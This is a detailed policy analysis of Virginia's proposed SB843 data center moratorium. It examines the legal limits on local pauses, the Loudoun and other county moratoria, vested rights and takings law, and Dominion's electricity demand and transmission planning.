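Press accounts name Roem as Perry's partner on SB843 but do not quote her on why she supports it. Her record suggests her reasons. When a House committee was about to table her proposed study in 2023, she said it only asked legislators "to look at what we're doing before we do it." She argued that Virginia needed to understand the consequences before expanding an industry that used so much water and energy.

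That is a natural argument for a pause, but JLARC has since studied the industry at length. Roem would now need to argue that Virginia has not acted on the findings, and her 2026 bills suggest that argument. Besides SB94, she reintroduced, word for word, the bill for a study of flexible electricity use that Youngkin had vetoed. Another bill, SB336, would have stopped data centers from running their dirtier generators during planned outages. She also proposed ending the sales tax exemption entirely, which she estimated would bring the state $1 billion in the first year.

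In February 2026 Perry spoke at a lobbying day in Richmond for groups that wanted stricter rules. She and three delegates warned about uncontrolled data center development and said action was overdue, according to the Piedmont Environmental Council's *General Assembly Leadership Appears Once Again Unwilling to Advance Data Center Reform* (2026). The House had already killed HB155 or was about to, and the bill Roem got through that session was the one she called the bare minimum.

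## The law on moratoria and the pauses counties have adopted

Officials in Loudoun and Stafford counties have said that state law doesn't allow a Virginia county to vote to stop approving data centers, so a statewide pause would have to come from the legislature. Several localities still adopted their own pauses in 2025 and 2026.

### Dillon's Rule and the Horne case

Virginia follows Dillon's Rule, which the Iowa judge John Dillon set out in the 1860s. Under the rule, a locality has only the powers that the legislature expressly gave it, those that the grants clearly imply, and the few it could not exist without. If there is reasonable doubt about whether a locality has a power, the courts decide that it doesn't.

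Virginia's zoning laws let a county divide its land into districts, require a special exception for some uses, and change its rules after public notice and a hearing, but they don't give the county a general power to stop making decisions while it works out new rules.

The leading case is *Board of Supervisors of Fairfax County v. Horne* (1975). Fairfax was growing fast, and its supervisors stopped accepting site plans and preliminary subdivision plats (drawings that divide land into lots) while the county rewrote its land-use plan. The Supreme Court of Virginia held that the board had no express or implied power to do this. State law required localities to act on such plans by a deadline, and a county could not suspend a duty the legislature had given it.

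*Horne* concerned drawings that staff must approve if they meet the written standards. The ruling's effect on rezonings and special exceptions, which a board is free to refuse, is less clear. Loudoun County told residents, in a notice published before it ended by-right approval, that its board must consider each of these applications on its merits, so a blanket refusal was "not legally permissible."

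Loudoun's county attorney, Leo Rogers, gave similar advice in July 2026, according to *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV*, a note to developers from the law firm Venable. He told the supervisors that the state Supreme Court had found moratoria generally impermissible and that the exceptions were narrow. His example was Virginia Beach, which delayed building permits during a water crisis. A county might try to argue that an electricity shortage is the same kind of emergency, but water is often a local service, and Loudoun does not run the grid.

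The legislature doesn't have this problem. Dillon's Rule limits localities, and the General Assembly can pass any law that the state and federal constitutions don't forbid. It could suspend the deadlines that *Horne* relied on, and a county that refused a site plan under SB843 would be obeying state law rather than exceeding its powers. (Maryland's counties have home rule, a broader grant of authority, and several have paused data centers without waiting for the state.)

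### How Loudoun got to a pause

Loudoun's supervisors took 20 months to move from stricter zoning to a pause. When they ended by-right approval on March 18, 2025, they also protected some pending projects. According to McGuireWoods' *Loudoun County Eliminates By-Right Use for Data Centers, Increasing Development Hurdles* (2025), a project could stay under the old rules if its developer had applied before February 12, 2025, and it was more than 500 feet from any home. The developer also had to pursue the application diligently and make no "substantial modification," which included enlarging the building by more than 5 percent.

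The zoning change was the first phase of a longer review. The second phase covers where data centers and substations may go, on-site power, battery storage, noise, building heights and parking. County staff first expected this phase to take about 14 months. When the board approved the plan for it in September 2025, project manager Abdul Jaffari said a final vote might come in December 2026, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun BOS approves Phase 2 of data center plan*. By September 2026 the county expected to finish in spring 2027.

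During the review, applications would keep coming in under standards that the board was about to replace. Loudoun Supervisor Juli Briskman, who had started the review, proposed a pause until it was done. On July 22, 2026, the board voted 6 to 1 to have staff draft the pause and return on September 15 with a legal analysis. News From The States' *Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes on data center* (2026) reported that Briskman wanted to put "a pause on all of it." She also said the county had come to depend too heavily on data centers for its revenue.

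The county probably could not pause "all of it." W.Media's *Data center capital Loudoun County moves to pause new data center builds* (2026) reports that the motion covered data center applications, site plans and substations. But Rogers warned that a pause likely could not include applications that staff, rather than the board, approve. *Horne* involved the same situation. The pause would therefore leave out the older projects with by-right status.

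The 23 older projects, data centers that developers had planned but not yet built, came up separately on September 1. Briskman and Supervisor Laura TeKrony wanted to end the projects' protection. FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal that would have halted 23 data* describes a resolution that would have put an expiration date on the plans. FOX 5 DC's *Vote delayed on proposal to halt Loudoun County data center projects* says the two supervisors wanted the projects to go through the new rules, public hearings and a board vote. Both accounts could be right if a project that missed the deadline would then have needed a special exception.

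The board postponed the decision to October 6 and asked Rogers for a legal opinion. Nicole Riley of the Data Center Coalition said the county was "just creating uncertainty," and other supporters of the industry warned of a legal battle. The exemptions seem to have still been in force on November 20, when ServerNews' *Округ Лаудон в «Аллее дата-центров» ввёл годовой мораторий на подачу заявок* (2026), a Russian report based on the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics, described them as current and added that the county might cancel them later.

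Two other disputes ended before the board voted on the pause. On October 21, Amazon dropped its plan for data centers on a former George Washington University campus in Ashburn, which residents and elected officials had been fighting (Alnwick, 2026, *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*). On November 5, the supervisors voted 6 to 3 to let Dominion build the Golden substation in Sterling, at one end of the disputed Golden–Mars line.

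Dominion won that vote partly by making a deal about a different site. According to All Virginia News' *Loudoun supervisors approve Dominion Golden Substation 6-3 after deal to power Sterling* (2026), Vantage had turned to gas turbines for its Sterling data center after learning that Dominion could not supply it until 2040. Dominion agreed to bring power there in about two years, after which the turbines would come down. The county had no say over the line, but it used its control of the substation to win this concession for the people living beside the turbines. Briskman, TeKrony and the board's chair, Phyllis Randall, voted no.

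### The vote of November 17, 2026

The board adopted the pause by 7 votes to 1, with one abstention. Yurrita (2026), in *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications*, reported that the pause would last 10 months, but Cornfield (2026), in *Loudoun County, U.S. Data Center Capital, Pauses New Data Center Projects*, reported 12 months.

The board backdated the 12-month pause to September 15, 2026, according to ServerNews, so it ends in mid-September 2027, just under 10 months after the vote. The board probably chose September 15 because staff were due to bring the proposal back that day.

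The pause covers "legislative" applications, those the supervisors vote on, for data centers and substations. EcoPortal's *Loudoun County en Virginia frena durante un año la aprobación de nuevos* (2026) reports that the county suspended processing of these applications and that the board may exempt projects that help keep the grid reliable. ServerNews describes a halt to accepting new applications. Work on pending ones probably stopped too, since ServerNews says the county will need several months to clear the backlog once the pause ends.

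| Loudoun's active applications in November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Data centers only | 10 |
| Data center and substation together | 10 |
| Substations not solely for grid reliability | 12 |
| Substations for grid reliability | 1 |
| **Total** | **33** |

Under a "moratorium" in Loudoun, county staff can still approve site plans for developers with by-right status. Work can continue on data centers already under construction, and the SCC can still approve transmission lines through the county.

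The county can defend the legality of the pause by arguing that *Horne* was about site plans, that it is postponing votes rather than refusing anyone, and that it has set a date to resume. State law also gives a board up to 12 months to decide a rezoning, unless the applicant agrees to wait longer, which may be why the pause is 12 months long. But if a company applied for a rezoning in, say, June 2026, the board's deadline would pass in June 2027 with the pause still running. That company would have a decent case, although it might win no more than a prompt vote, and the board could still reject the rezoning.

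FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County weighs data center pause as Spanberger opposes statewide ban* reported that in an August 2026 notice, the county board still maintained that Virginia law gave it no power to halt new data center applications. A developer's lawyer would certainly quote that notice against a pause, and the county would have to explain it.

If SB843 passes, it would overlap with the last 11 weeks of Loudoun's pause and then continue for almost three more years. It would also cover site plans, so it could stop by-right projects that the county's pause doesn't cover.

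### What other localities have done

Local pauses are new in Virginia. *Virginia Moratoria* (2026), a catalog of infrastructure moratoria, listed only one in the state as of April 2026, and it had already ended. It was in Fluvanna County, in central Virginia, where data centers were a by-right use in two industrial districts. On September 17, 2025, the supervisors stopped taking new data center applications and told staff to write rules requiring a special use permit. The moratorium was set to end on January 31, 2026, so it lasted at most four and a half months.

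Fluvanna used its pause to close a gap in its zoning. If a county announces that it will end by-right approval in five months, every developer with suitable land has a reason to apply before then. A short pause prevents that rush, and it ends before many companies would find it worthwhile to sue.

**Chesapeake**, a city in southeastern Virginia, voted in July 2026 to delay reviewing data center applications for eight months while it amends its comprehensive plan, the document that guides its zoning. The pause should end around March 2027. Michelle Ueltschi of the Chesapeake Climate Action Fund, an environmental group, called the pause a model for state lawmakers and urged the city to use the time to restrict on-site diesel and gas generators. Neighboring Suffolk was also holding off on new applications while it reviewed its rules.

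The status of **Front Royal** and **Warren County** is less clear because the town is the county seat but has its own government and zoning. Venable reports that "Front Royal/Warren County" adopted a moratorium in June 2026. News From The States reported at the end of July that the town was drafting a policy to ban data centers from every zoning district. Both reports can be true if the moratorium was meant to last until the ban was ready.

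The ban may be on firmer legal ground than the pause because the town could cite a statute to defend it. State law lets localities decide which uses belong in which districts, and a town that removes data centers from its list of allowed uses is using that power. A court might still ask whether it is reasonable to exclude a lawful business from the whole town.

**Prince William County** has never adopted a moratorium. In July 2023 its supervisors voted 5 to 3 against suspending most land-use decisions between that November's election and the start of the next board's term. The proposal could have delayed the PW Digital Gateway, the large project that Roem had tried to restrict. The vote split along party lines, with Democrats opposed and Republicans in favor (Massimo, 2023, *Prince William County Board Defeats Measure to Pause Land-Use Projects Like PW*).

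The county has used ordinary zoning powers instead. On July 7, 2026, the board unanimously refused to change its comprehensive plan for Dulles South, a proposed data center development of nearly 2,000 acres, according to WTOP News' *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026). On September 22, it voted unanimously to shrink the overlay zone where data centers had been allowed by right since 2016. The board exempted projects already built, under construction or operating under an existing site plan.

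*DPA2026-00006* (2026), Prince William County's official record of the amendment, shows that the board began that change in March and told staff to stop work on it in May. Reports also disagree about how far the final version goes. The headline of Lewis's *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals* suggests that by-right approval is over, but the article says the special use permit requirement applies outside the opportunity zone, so some by-right land may remain inside it.

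At the same meeting, the board unanimously rejected a Dominion substation on Vint Hill Road. Roem spoke there against "runaway corporate greed," three weeks before she and Perry released SB843. Dominion said the substation was essential for homes, schools and hospitals as well as data centers.

Stafford County has tightened its rules on data centers without a moratorium. In June 2026 it had 11 data center applications under review, and residents wanted them stopped. Planning director Michael Zuraf and county leaders said a halt in the middle of the process would not be legally viable and worried about vested rights and due process claims, according to Potomac Local News' *Stafford County Processes 11 Data Center Applications as State Budget Fight Looms* (2026). The county had adopted larger setbacks and new sound requirements in 2025, and it had received no new applications since September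 2025.

It's hard to know how much of that was due to the rules, because Dominion had also stopped giving developers early letters confirming that power would be available, which makes any new site riskier. Still, nine months without an application is about what a moratorium would have produced. SB843 could also stop the 11 older projects, which Stafford thought it had no power to do itself. Stafford can still delay individual projects. Its board voted to defer the applications for the 99-acre Potomac Creek Campus over concerns that enslaved people's graves were on the site.

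Fairfax County made a similar zoning change in September 2024, when it began requiring a special exception for almost all data centers but processed pending applications under the old rules, according to McGuireWoods' *Fairfax County Board Adopts Data Center Zoning Changes* (2024). In December 2025 the county added noise studies and larger setbacks for substations but still allowed substations by right in industrial areas, according to Fairfax County's *Board of Supervisors Approves Electrical Substation Zoning Amendment* (2025). By July 2026, staff in Frederick County, in the northern Shenandoah Valley, were drafting an end to by-right approval.

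### What localities want from the state

No county or city appears to have taken a formal position on SB843. Spotsylvania County came closest in August 2026, two months before Perry released the bill. *Prince William Supervisor Boddye Seeks Authority to Pause High-Demand Projects as Spotsylvania* (Kiser, 2026) reports that the county's supervisors voted 4 to 2 to urge Governor Spanberger to enact a statewide moratorium so that Virginia could study the industry's future. A governor cannot enact a law alone, so the request would in practice need a bill like Perry's.

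Kenny Boddye, a supervisor in Prince William, made a smaller request that same week, asking the state to give localities explicit authority to defer decisions on data centers and other projects that use a lot of water or power while officials study the effects. Kiser reports that Boddye has taken substantial campaign contributions from data center developers and landowners, and that he works for a firm marketing a data center site in West Virginia, which might benefit from a pause in Virginia. But his legal point doesn't depend on his motives. Under Dillon's Rule, a short state law could give every county the power that Loudoun is now trying to use without such a law.

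In August, Governor Spanberger said that some localities might choose to create a moratorium and that "that is a local choice." At the time, Loudoun County's official view was that it could not adopt one. If the governor wants to leave pauses to the counties, the state will need a law that makes them legal.

Unlike SB843, Boddye's version would also let counties that want data centers keep approving them. But a county-by-county system would do little to limit demand on the shared electric grid, because a developer refused in Loudoun could build in the next county and draw on the same power plants.

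### Vested rights

The legislature's power to stop data centers is limited, and companies partway through the approval process when the ban began would be the most likely to sue.

Virginia's vested rights statute protects a landowner if three conditions hold. First, the government must have taken a "significant affirmative governmental act" that allows a specific project. Second, the owner must have relied on that act in good faith. Third, the owner must have taken on extensive obligations or spent substantial money while diligently pursuing the project. The statute lists acts that count, including a rezoning for a specific use or density, a special exception with conditions, and an approved site plan. A developer's application does not count, because the act must be the government's.

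These rules would sort the projects caught by SB843 roughly as follows:

- A company with an approved site plan and money in the ground has a strong claim. Its plan is normally valid for at least five years, so a three-year wait for an air permit could use up most of that time.
- A company with a rezoning specifically for a data center, but no site plan, has a plausible claim if it has already spent heavily on design.
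- A company that owns by-right land and has no approved plan probably has no claim, even if it paid a high price. General zoning that happens to allow data centers isn't approval of a particular one.
- A company with only a pending application has the weakest case.

A 1972 ruling, *Board of Supervisors of Fairfax County v. Medical Structures*, gives the second group some support. The developer in that case had a special use permit and had filed a site plan, but the county changed the zoning before approving the plan. The Supreme Court of Virginia held that the developer had a vested right because it had pursued the plan diligently and spent substantial money in good faith.

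The vested rights statute may not protect any of these companies from SB843, because it covers later changes to a *zoning ordinance* and SB843 would be a state law. The legislature wrote the statute and could override it in one sentence, but it can't override the constitution. Virginia's constitution requires compensation when the state takes or damages private property for public use, and courts are wary of laws that destroy rights an owner has already acquired.

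The state could argue that SB843 destroys nothing, because the rezoning would still be in effect in 2030. That argument is fair if a company can leave its land idle, but weak if the company has loans to repay and a tenant who will go elsewhere. The easiest fix would be to exempt projects with vested rights, although the moratorium would then cover fewer projects. Press accounts of SB843 mention no such exemption.

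The same questions apply to Loudoun's 23 protected projects. Some probably have earlier rezonings that would count as an affirmative act. Others may have little more than an application and the county's 2025 resolution, and it is debatable whether a resolution covering a whole class of projects approves any one of them. The supervisors had good reason to ask for a legal opinion before they voted.

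### Tahoe-Sierra and the length of the ban

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. A regulation that goes too far can count as a taking, and landowners have argued that a moratorium is a taking for as long as it lasts.

The US Supreme Court ruled on temporary building moratoria in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The agency had stopped nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe while it wrote a regional plan, using two consecutive moratoria that lasted 32 months in total. The landowners argued that the government must compensate owners whenever it bars all use of their land, even temporarily. The court rejected that rule by 6 votes to 3.

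Under *Tahoe-Sierra*, a government may still have to compensate landowners for some moratoria. Courts must weigh each case under a test from *Penn Central* (1978), a dispute over building above New York's Grand Central Terminal. They consider how much the rule costs the owner, whether it upsets the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and what kind of government action it is. The court in *Tahoe-Sierra* also suggested that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism." It accepted the 32-month moratorium because the trial court found that the agency reasonably needed that long to write its plan.

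SB843 would last 36 months, four months longer than the Tahoe moratoria and three times the one-year mark. But it would restrict landowners much less. The Tahoe owners could build almost nothing, not even a house. Under SB843, an owner in Loudoun could still build a warehouse or an office building if the zoning allowed it, or rent the land to a farmer.

The loss could still be large. FOX 5 DC reported that the owner of a Woodbridge farm valued at $2 million initially listed it for $50 million because of demand from data centers. If a company had paid that price and a ban reduced the land to its farm value, the company would lose 96 percent on paper. The real loss should be smaller because buyers would account for the ban's end date. A court would also consider what the company had a right to expect. If the company needed a special use permit that the county board could refuse, it had bought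 only a chance to build a data center, which it would regain in 2030.

The state would find it hardest to defend the purpose of the delay. The Tahoe agency was writing a plan during its moratorium, and Loudoun has a zoning review with a schedule. SB843, as reported so far, requires no such work. A landowner could reasonably ask what the state was doing in month 30 that justified the wait. The bill would be easier to defend if it assigned a study with a deadline, and perhaps ended the ban early once the new rules were in place.

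Most takings claims under *Penn Central* fail, and a challenge to the whole bill probably would too. Individual companies with unusually heavy losses would have a better chance. If one won, the state would usually have to compensate it for the period of the moratorium, but the moratorium could stay in force.

### Federal power over the grid

Federal law could limit a different part of the bill. Under the Federal Power Act, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. States keep control over local distribution lines, retail service and power plants. A valid federal rule overrides a state law that conflicts with it.

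The state has authority over local land-use approvals and ordinary distribution lines. Its authority is less certain over interconnection, which Potomac Local News lists among the things the state ban would cover. A small data center connects to distribution lines, but a very large one may connect directly to the transmission grid, where both the state and FERC have a claim to authority.

In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright pushed FERC to assert that claim, directing it to consider federal rules for connecting loads above 20 MW to the transmission system. If a federal rule gave large customers a right to connect on certain terms, Virginia could have trouble enforcing a three-year ban on those connections. The length of the ban would hardly matter, because a valid federal rule overrides any state law that conflicts with it.

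A developer who won that argument would still need the county to approve a site plan, because the right to connect to a transmission line doesn't include a right to build on a particular piece of land in Sterling. Congress could try to override state and local land-use decisions for data centers, but the Federal Power Act doesn't do that. SB843's local ban could therefore stop most new projects even if a court struck down all of the bill's interconnection provisions.

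## Electricity demand and new transmission lines

SB843 would probably do little to slow growth in electricity demand during its three years in force. Dominion has signed contracts with data centers for far more power than it can connect by 2030, and those already connected draw less than half of what their contracts allow. The bill could have more effect on the transmission lines and power plants that Virginia builds in the 2030s.

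### From a request for service to a power plant

As the monopoly utility in its territory, Dominion must by law serve every customer there, however large. It can make a 300 MW data center wait for a transmission line but cannot refuse service.

A developer signs three contracts with Dominion in sequence, according to a letter to PJM from the director of Dominion's data center practice (Blackwell, 2026).

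1. **Engineering letter of authorization.** The developer shows that it controls a site, submits an engineered site plan and pays a $250,000 deposit. Dominion's engineers then spend 9 to 12 months working out what equipment the project needs, what it will cost and when power could arrive. The developer can still walk away.
2. **Construction letter of authorization.** The developer has 90 days to request this contract and another 90 to sign it, or Dominion cancels the project. After the signing, Dominion reserves capacity for the project, and a developer that pulls out must repay what Dominion has spent. The developer also pays deposits on equipment that takes a long time to arrive, typically three years before the power comes on.
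3. **Electric service agreement.** This contract sets the amount of power the customer may draw. Dominion will not install a meter without it.

Together these steps take about four years, provided the nearby grid has room.

A large data center usually needs its own substation, where transformers lower the voltage of the incoming power. In Northern Virginia, the lines feeding these substations are mostly 230-kilovolt lines. Planning a connection is slow. PJM's *Dominion Local Plan* (2026) includes a delivery point called Baritone, for a data center of more than 100 MW in Stafford County. Dominion presented the need for it in February 2024 and its solution 20 months later, in October 2025.

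Planners also have to plan for equipment failures. The simplest way for Dominion to supply its new Atlas substation would be to extend two lines from the neighboring Gemini substation. Dominion rejected that design because losing the two lines that feed Gemini would have cut off both substations, breaking a 300 MW limit on how much load one such failure may drop. According to project documents that PJM (2026) published in August, the estimated cost of the work has risen from $10.0 million to $52.9 million. Nearly all of that is for substation equipment, with only $2.2 million for the lines.

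The 500-kilovolt lines carry bulk power over long distances and feed the 230-kilovolt lines. Electricity spreads across every available path, so a new data center in Ashburn can overload a line several counties away. PJM simulates the whole network, including failures, to find which parts need upgrades.

Power plants have to generate electricity at the moment customers use it. Natural gas supplied 57 percent of the electricity generated in Virginia in 2025, nuclear plants 28 percent and solar 7 percent, according to PJM's *2025 Virginia State Infrastructure Report* (2026). Virginia uses more electricity than it generates and imports the difference from other states. Some of those imports come from plants that Virginia utilities own elsewhere, so the state is less dependent on outside suppliers than its imports suggest.

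### Demand so far, and the forecasts

In October 2025, Dominion's chief executive, Bob Blue, said the company had connected 450 data centers, which bought more than 25 percent of the electricity it sold in Virginia (S&P Global, 2025). The percentage excludes sales by the cooperatives, which also have large data center customers, so it is not the statewide share.

The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Commercial electricity sales have soared in Virginia, driven by data centers* (2026) found that annual electricity sales to businesses in the state rose by nearly 30 million megawatt-hours between 2019 and 2025, growing much faster than in any other state except Texas. In the first quarter of 2026, Dominion's Virginia sales were 4 percent higher than a year earlier, and its commercial sales were up 8.4 percent, mostly because of data centers, according to Utility Dive (2026).

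Utilities build for the hour of highest demand, called the peak. PJM's Dominion zone covers most of Virginia. The zone's summer peak was 23,905 MW in 2025, 23 percent higher than in 2019. Its winter peak rose by 45 percent over six years, to 25,413 MW in the winter of 2025–26. The causes include data centers, electric heat in more homes, and more electric cars.

PJM expects the zone's summer peak to grow by an average of 5.4 percent a year over the next ten years, a total of about 69 percent. A year earlier, it forecast annual growth of 6.3 percent. In its January report, PJM (2026) lowered its forecast for the whole region through 2032, citing new assumptions about electric vehicles, the economy and large customers. For the early years, it now counts a large project only if the customer has made a firm commitment, such as a construction contract. For later years, it also counts less certain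 projects but reduces their projected demand.

PJM also publishes how much of the forecast comes from large customers in the Dominion zone, nearly all of them data centers. These figures include data centers already running.

| Year | Large customers' demand at the summer peak, Dominion zone (MW) |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 7,066 |
| 2027 | 8,925 |
| 2030 | 13,896 |
| 2035 | 22,426 |
| 2040 | 31,350 |
| 2045 | 35,010 |

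Dominion forecasts much lower demand from its own data center customers, rising from 4 GW in 2025 to 16.6 GW by 2046. The cooperatives, whose territory lies inside the same zone, probably account for most of the difference.

In December 2024, JLARC projected that Virginia's electricity demand would double within ten years if data center growth were unconstrained, and expected that building enough to supply even half of that growth would be difficult. Doubling in ten years requires growth of about 7 percent a year, which is higher than PJM's current forecast and the 4 percent growth in Dominion's sales in early 2026. These figures are only roughly comparable, because JLARC forecast total statewide use, PJM forecasts peak demand in one zone, and Dominion's sales in a single quarter depend on the weather.

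JLARC's forecast that electricity demand would double also assumed that every company would get its power on time, which is not happening. So far, its warning about infrastructure has been more accurate than that forecast.

### The wait for a connection

By February 2026, data centers had asked Dominion for 70 GW, nearly three times its record demand, according to JoJack's *Dominion prepares for 70,000 MW in data center demand* (2026). *Large Load Forecasting for Operational Outage Scheduling* (Ghosh, June 2026) reports that about 25 GW of these requests had projected connection dates through 2031, while the other 45 GW were still under study and had no dates. A company that applied in late 2026 would therefore probably wait until after 2031. Some sites have faced longer waits, such as Vantage's in Sterling, which originally had to wait until 2040.

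Ghosh, an engineer at Dominion, also reported about 10 new requests a month, which together add 2 to 3 GW to the queue. At that pace, three years of requests would add another 72 to 108 GW, far more than Virginia will need. A place in the queue is cheap compared with a data center, so a company can request power at several sites and build at one.

Dominion's signed contracts are a better guide to demand, although the first of the three contract stages commits a developer to very little. *Dominion sees $137M net income boost from rate increase* (DiGangi, 2026) reported that Dominion had 54.9 GW of data center capacity at some stage of contracting in October 2026. Just over 12 GW of it had reached the last stage, the electric service agreement.

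| Stage | July 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering letter | 30.1 GW | not broken out |
| Construction letter | 7.1 GW | not broken out |
| Electric service agreement | 9.8 GW | just over 12 GW |
| **Total** | **47 GW** | **54.9 GW** |

Data centers make it harder to shorten the wait. To connect a new line or replace an old transformer, crews often have to switch off nearby equipment while the rest of the network carries the load. Utilities used to do much of this work in spring and fall, when people need little heating or cooling. But a hyperscale data center draws almost the same power all day in every season. Ghosh describes a shrinking margin in spring and fall, and says Dominion schedules some of its work in Data Center Alley for the winter.

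### The Golden–Mars line

The SCC approved the Golden–Mars line in June 2026 over the objections of homeowners and the school board. The line would run from the Golden substation in Sterling to the Mars substation near Dulles airport, with a 500-kilovolt circuit and a 230-kilovolt circuit on the same poles. The 500-kilovolt circuit would bring bulk power closer to Data Center Alley and provide another route for power if a different line failed.

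The line is part of a 500-kilovolt loop around eastern Loudoun. Another part, Aspen–Golden, starts near Leesburg and led to a similar dispute. Loudoun County and residents of Lansdowne, a development along the route, wanted Dominion to bury a section of Aspen–Golden, but the SCC approved an overhead line.

Dominion has its approvals for Golden–Mars and the Golden substation but still needs the right to cross some owners' land.

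SB843 would do little for the homeowners, even apart from its timing, because Dominion planned the loop for data centers already open or under construction as well as for later ones. If the county never approved another data center, those buildings would still need power, and the companies in them could still increase their use.

### How long growth would last without new approvals

The rise in capacity under Dominion's service agreements gives a reasonable rough estimate of how much Dominion connects each year, because a developer signs an agreement shortly before its building gets power. Capacity under these agreements rose from 8.8 GW in December 2024, according to Utility Dive, to just over 12 GW in October 2026. That is a gain of about 3.2 GW in 22 months, or 1.75 GW a year.

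Dominion has about 43 GW under contract that it has not connected, which is the 54.9 GW total minus the 12 GW already connected. How much of that power will be needed depends on how many of the projects are built.

| Projects that go ahead | Capacity waiting | Time to connect it at 1.75 GW a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every contract, October 2026 | 43 GW | about 25 years |
| Construction letters and a quarter of engineering letters, July 2025 | 14.6 GW | about 8 years |
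| Construction letters only, July 2025 | 7.1 GW | about 4 years |

The first row is much too high as a forecast. Many developers with engineering letters will drop out, and SB843 would stop many of the others, because a developer can sign an engineering letter before the county has approved anything. The one-quarter share in the second row is only an illustration.

The last row is the most useful for judging the bill, because developers with construction letters have accepted real financial risk and many probably have their local approvals. If Dominion has about 7 GW of these projects when the moratorium begins in July 2027, connecting them would take until mid-2031, a year after the moratorium ends. It could take less time, since some projects would still lack a permit and be blocked, and Dominion could also start connecting projects faster.

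At the recent pace, Dominion would connect about 5 GW during the three-year moratorium, an eighth of the capacity now waiting. The backlog rose from about 31 GW to 43 GW in 22 months, while Dominion connected 3.2 GW. The speed at which Dominion can build lines and substations currently limits growth, so a halt in approvals would shorten the queue well before it slowed the rate of connection.

**Existing data centers** could add a lot of demand on their own. In 2025, Dominion's data centers drew 4 GW at the peak under agreements that allowed 9.8 GW. Companies contract for a full building and then take years to fill it with computers. In its forecasts, PJM (2026) assumes that a large customer takes at least 36 months to reach its full demand and ends up using 70 percent of its contracted capacity, unless the utility can support a different figure. At 70 percent, the 12 GW now under service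 agreements would draw 8.4 GW, more than twice the 2025 peak, without any further county approvals. These customers may never reach 70 percent, since as a group they have used about 41 percent of their contracted capacity.

Blackwell's letter makes the stronger claim that capacity under service agreements and construction letters already supports Dominion's forecast through 2045. If so, even a long ban on new projects would hardly change demand. But the letter compares 16.9 GW of contracted capacity with a forecast of 16.6 GW of actual demand, so the claim holds only if customers use nearly all of their contracted capacity. If they used 70 percent, their demand would be about 11.8 GW. The rest of the forecast demand would have to come from new projects, which SB843 could delay.

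All of this assumes that Dominion could keep connecting buildings that already have approval. If SB843 also blocked work on distribution lines that serve only data centers, as one press account suggests, projects with signed contracts could stop too. Demand growth would then come mainly from existing data centers filling up, and the bill would slow it much sooner.

### Lines and plants that Virginia would still need

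PJM forecasts that electricity demand from large customers in the Dominion zone will rise by about 5 GW between 2027 and 2030. Because PJM counts only firm commitments in the early years of its forecast, most of that increase should come from projects that already have contracts. Virginia would need transmission lines and power plants to serve those projects with or without SB843.

PJM's 2025 regional plan includes about $7.2 billion of transmission projects in Virginia. Of that, $5.4 billion is for baseline projects, which fix places where PJM's simulations show the grid would violate reliability rules. Many of these projects serve the whole network, and PJM would probably keep the ones planned for this decade. It could postpone or shrink later ones if its demand forecast fell.

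Another $1.5 billion is for supplemental projects, which utilities propose for their own reasons. One example is Baritone, a delivery point for a data center in Stafford County. If the county could not approve the data center, nobody would need the delivery point, so connections like this are the easiest lines to avoid. But supplemental projects also include work such as replacing old lines and equipment, which would still be necessary under a moratorium.

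Dominion filed a new long-range plan with the SCC on October 15, 2026, two days after Perry released SB843. The plan calls for nearly 9 GW of new gas plants, more than all the gas plants Dominion now has in Virginia, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Dominion Talks Batteries, Plans 9 GW of Gas; Merger Nears Showdown* (2026). SB843 would come too late to affect one plant, in Chesterfield County, that is already going ahead, or Dominion's 2.6 GW offshore wind farm, which had all its foundations in place by early 2026, as Utility Dive reported.

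The later gas plants are less certain. If the moratorium delayed every large project of the 2030s by exactly three years, large customers in the Dominion zone would need 17.7 GW in 2035, the amount PJM now expects for 2032, instead of 22.4 GW. The difference of 4.7 GW is about half the gas capacity in Dominion's plan. By 2045 the gap would shrink to about 2 GW, because PJM expects growth to slow.

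That probably overestimates the delay, since companies with contracts would keep building and others could prepare during the pause. But some companies might leave Virginia for good, which would make the reduction permanent. Even a temporary delay could be useful if today's forecasts are too high, because a utility that waits three years might find it doesn't need to build a gas plant that would last for decades.

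Companies that left Virginia might build in nearby states. A data center in Ohio or Pennsylvania draws on the same regional electricity market, so PJM would still need power plants to supply it. Virginia would avoid the local substations and some of the transmission lines, which would be built in another state instead.

In the case on Dominion's 2024 plan, the State Corporation Commission (2025) listed extra modeling that removed projected growth in data center load, which can show which power plants depend on data centers. One version followed the lowest-cost plan, and another met the state's clean energy law. Both remove more growth than SB843 would, because the bill would leave many contracted projects alone. A model of the bill would keep those projects, stop new approvals from 2027 to 2030, and then let approvals resume.

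### What Virginia could plan in three years

A three-year moratorium would be long enough to write a good plan, but not to build most of what the plan calls for. Major transmission lines take five to seven years, so a line that Dominion proposed on the first day would still be unfinished when the moratorium ended.

Some power sources could come online sooner. As of August 2026, Virginia had 94 power projects with signed grid agreements, totaling 11.7 GW, according to PJM's infrastructure report. Of these, 67 were solar farms, 18 were batteries and only 2 were gas plants. PJM was studying another 45.4 GW. But these figures are the projects' maximum output. Solar panels produce least in winter, and the Dominion zone's latest winter peak was higher than its summer peak. Batteries only store power that other sources generate.

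Virginia could use the moratorium to find out how much of the demand is real. Counties know which sites they have approved, while Dominion and the cooperatives know who has signed contracts but treat much of that information as confidential. Someone with access to both could work out which projects in the 43 GW have approved land, which are duplicates and which lines the projects share. The SCC is the obvious choice because it already regulates Dominion and HB892 requires an investigation of utilities' demand forecasts.

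PJM has started to involve the states in its forecasting, and plans an informal state review of what utilities submit about large customers for the 2027 forecast. It expects to settle the figures in November or December 2026, according to Mooney's *Large Load Adjustment Request Timeline* (2026). PJM published its last forecast in mid-January, so the next one may come out as Virginia legislators begin to debate SB843.

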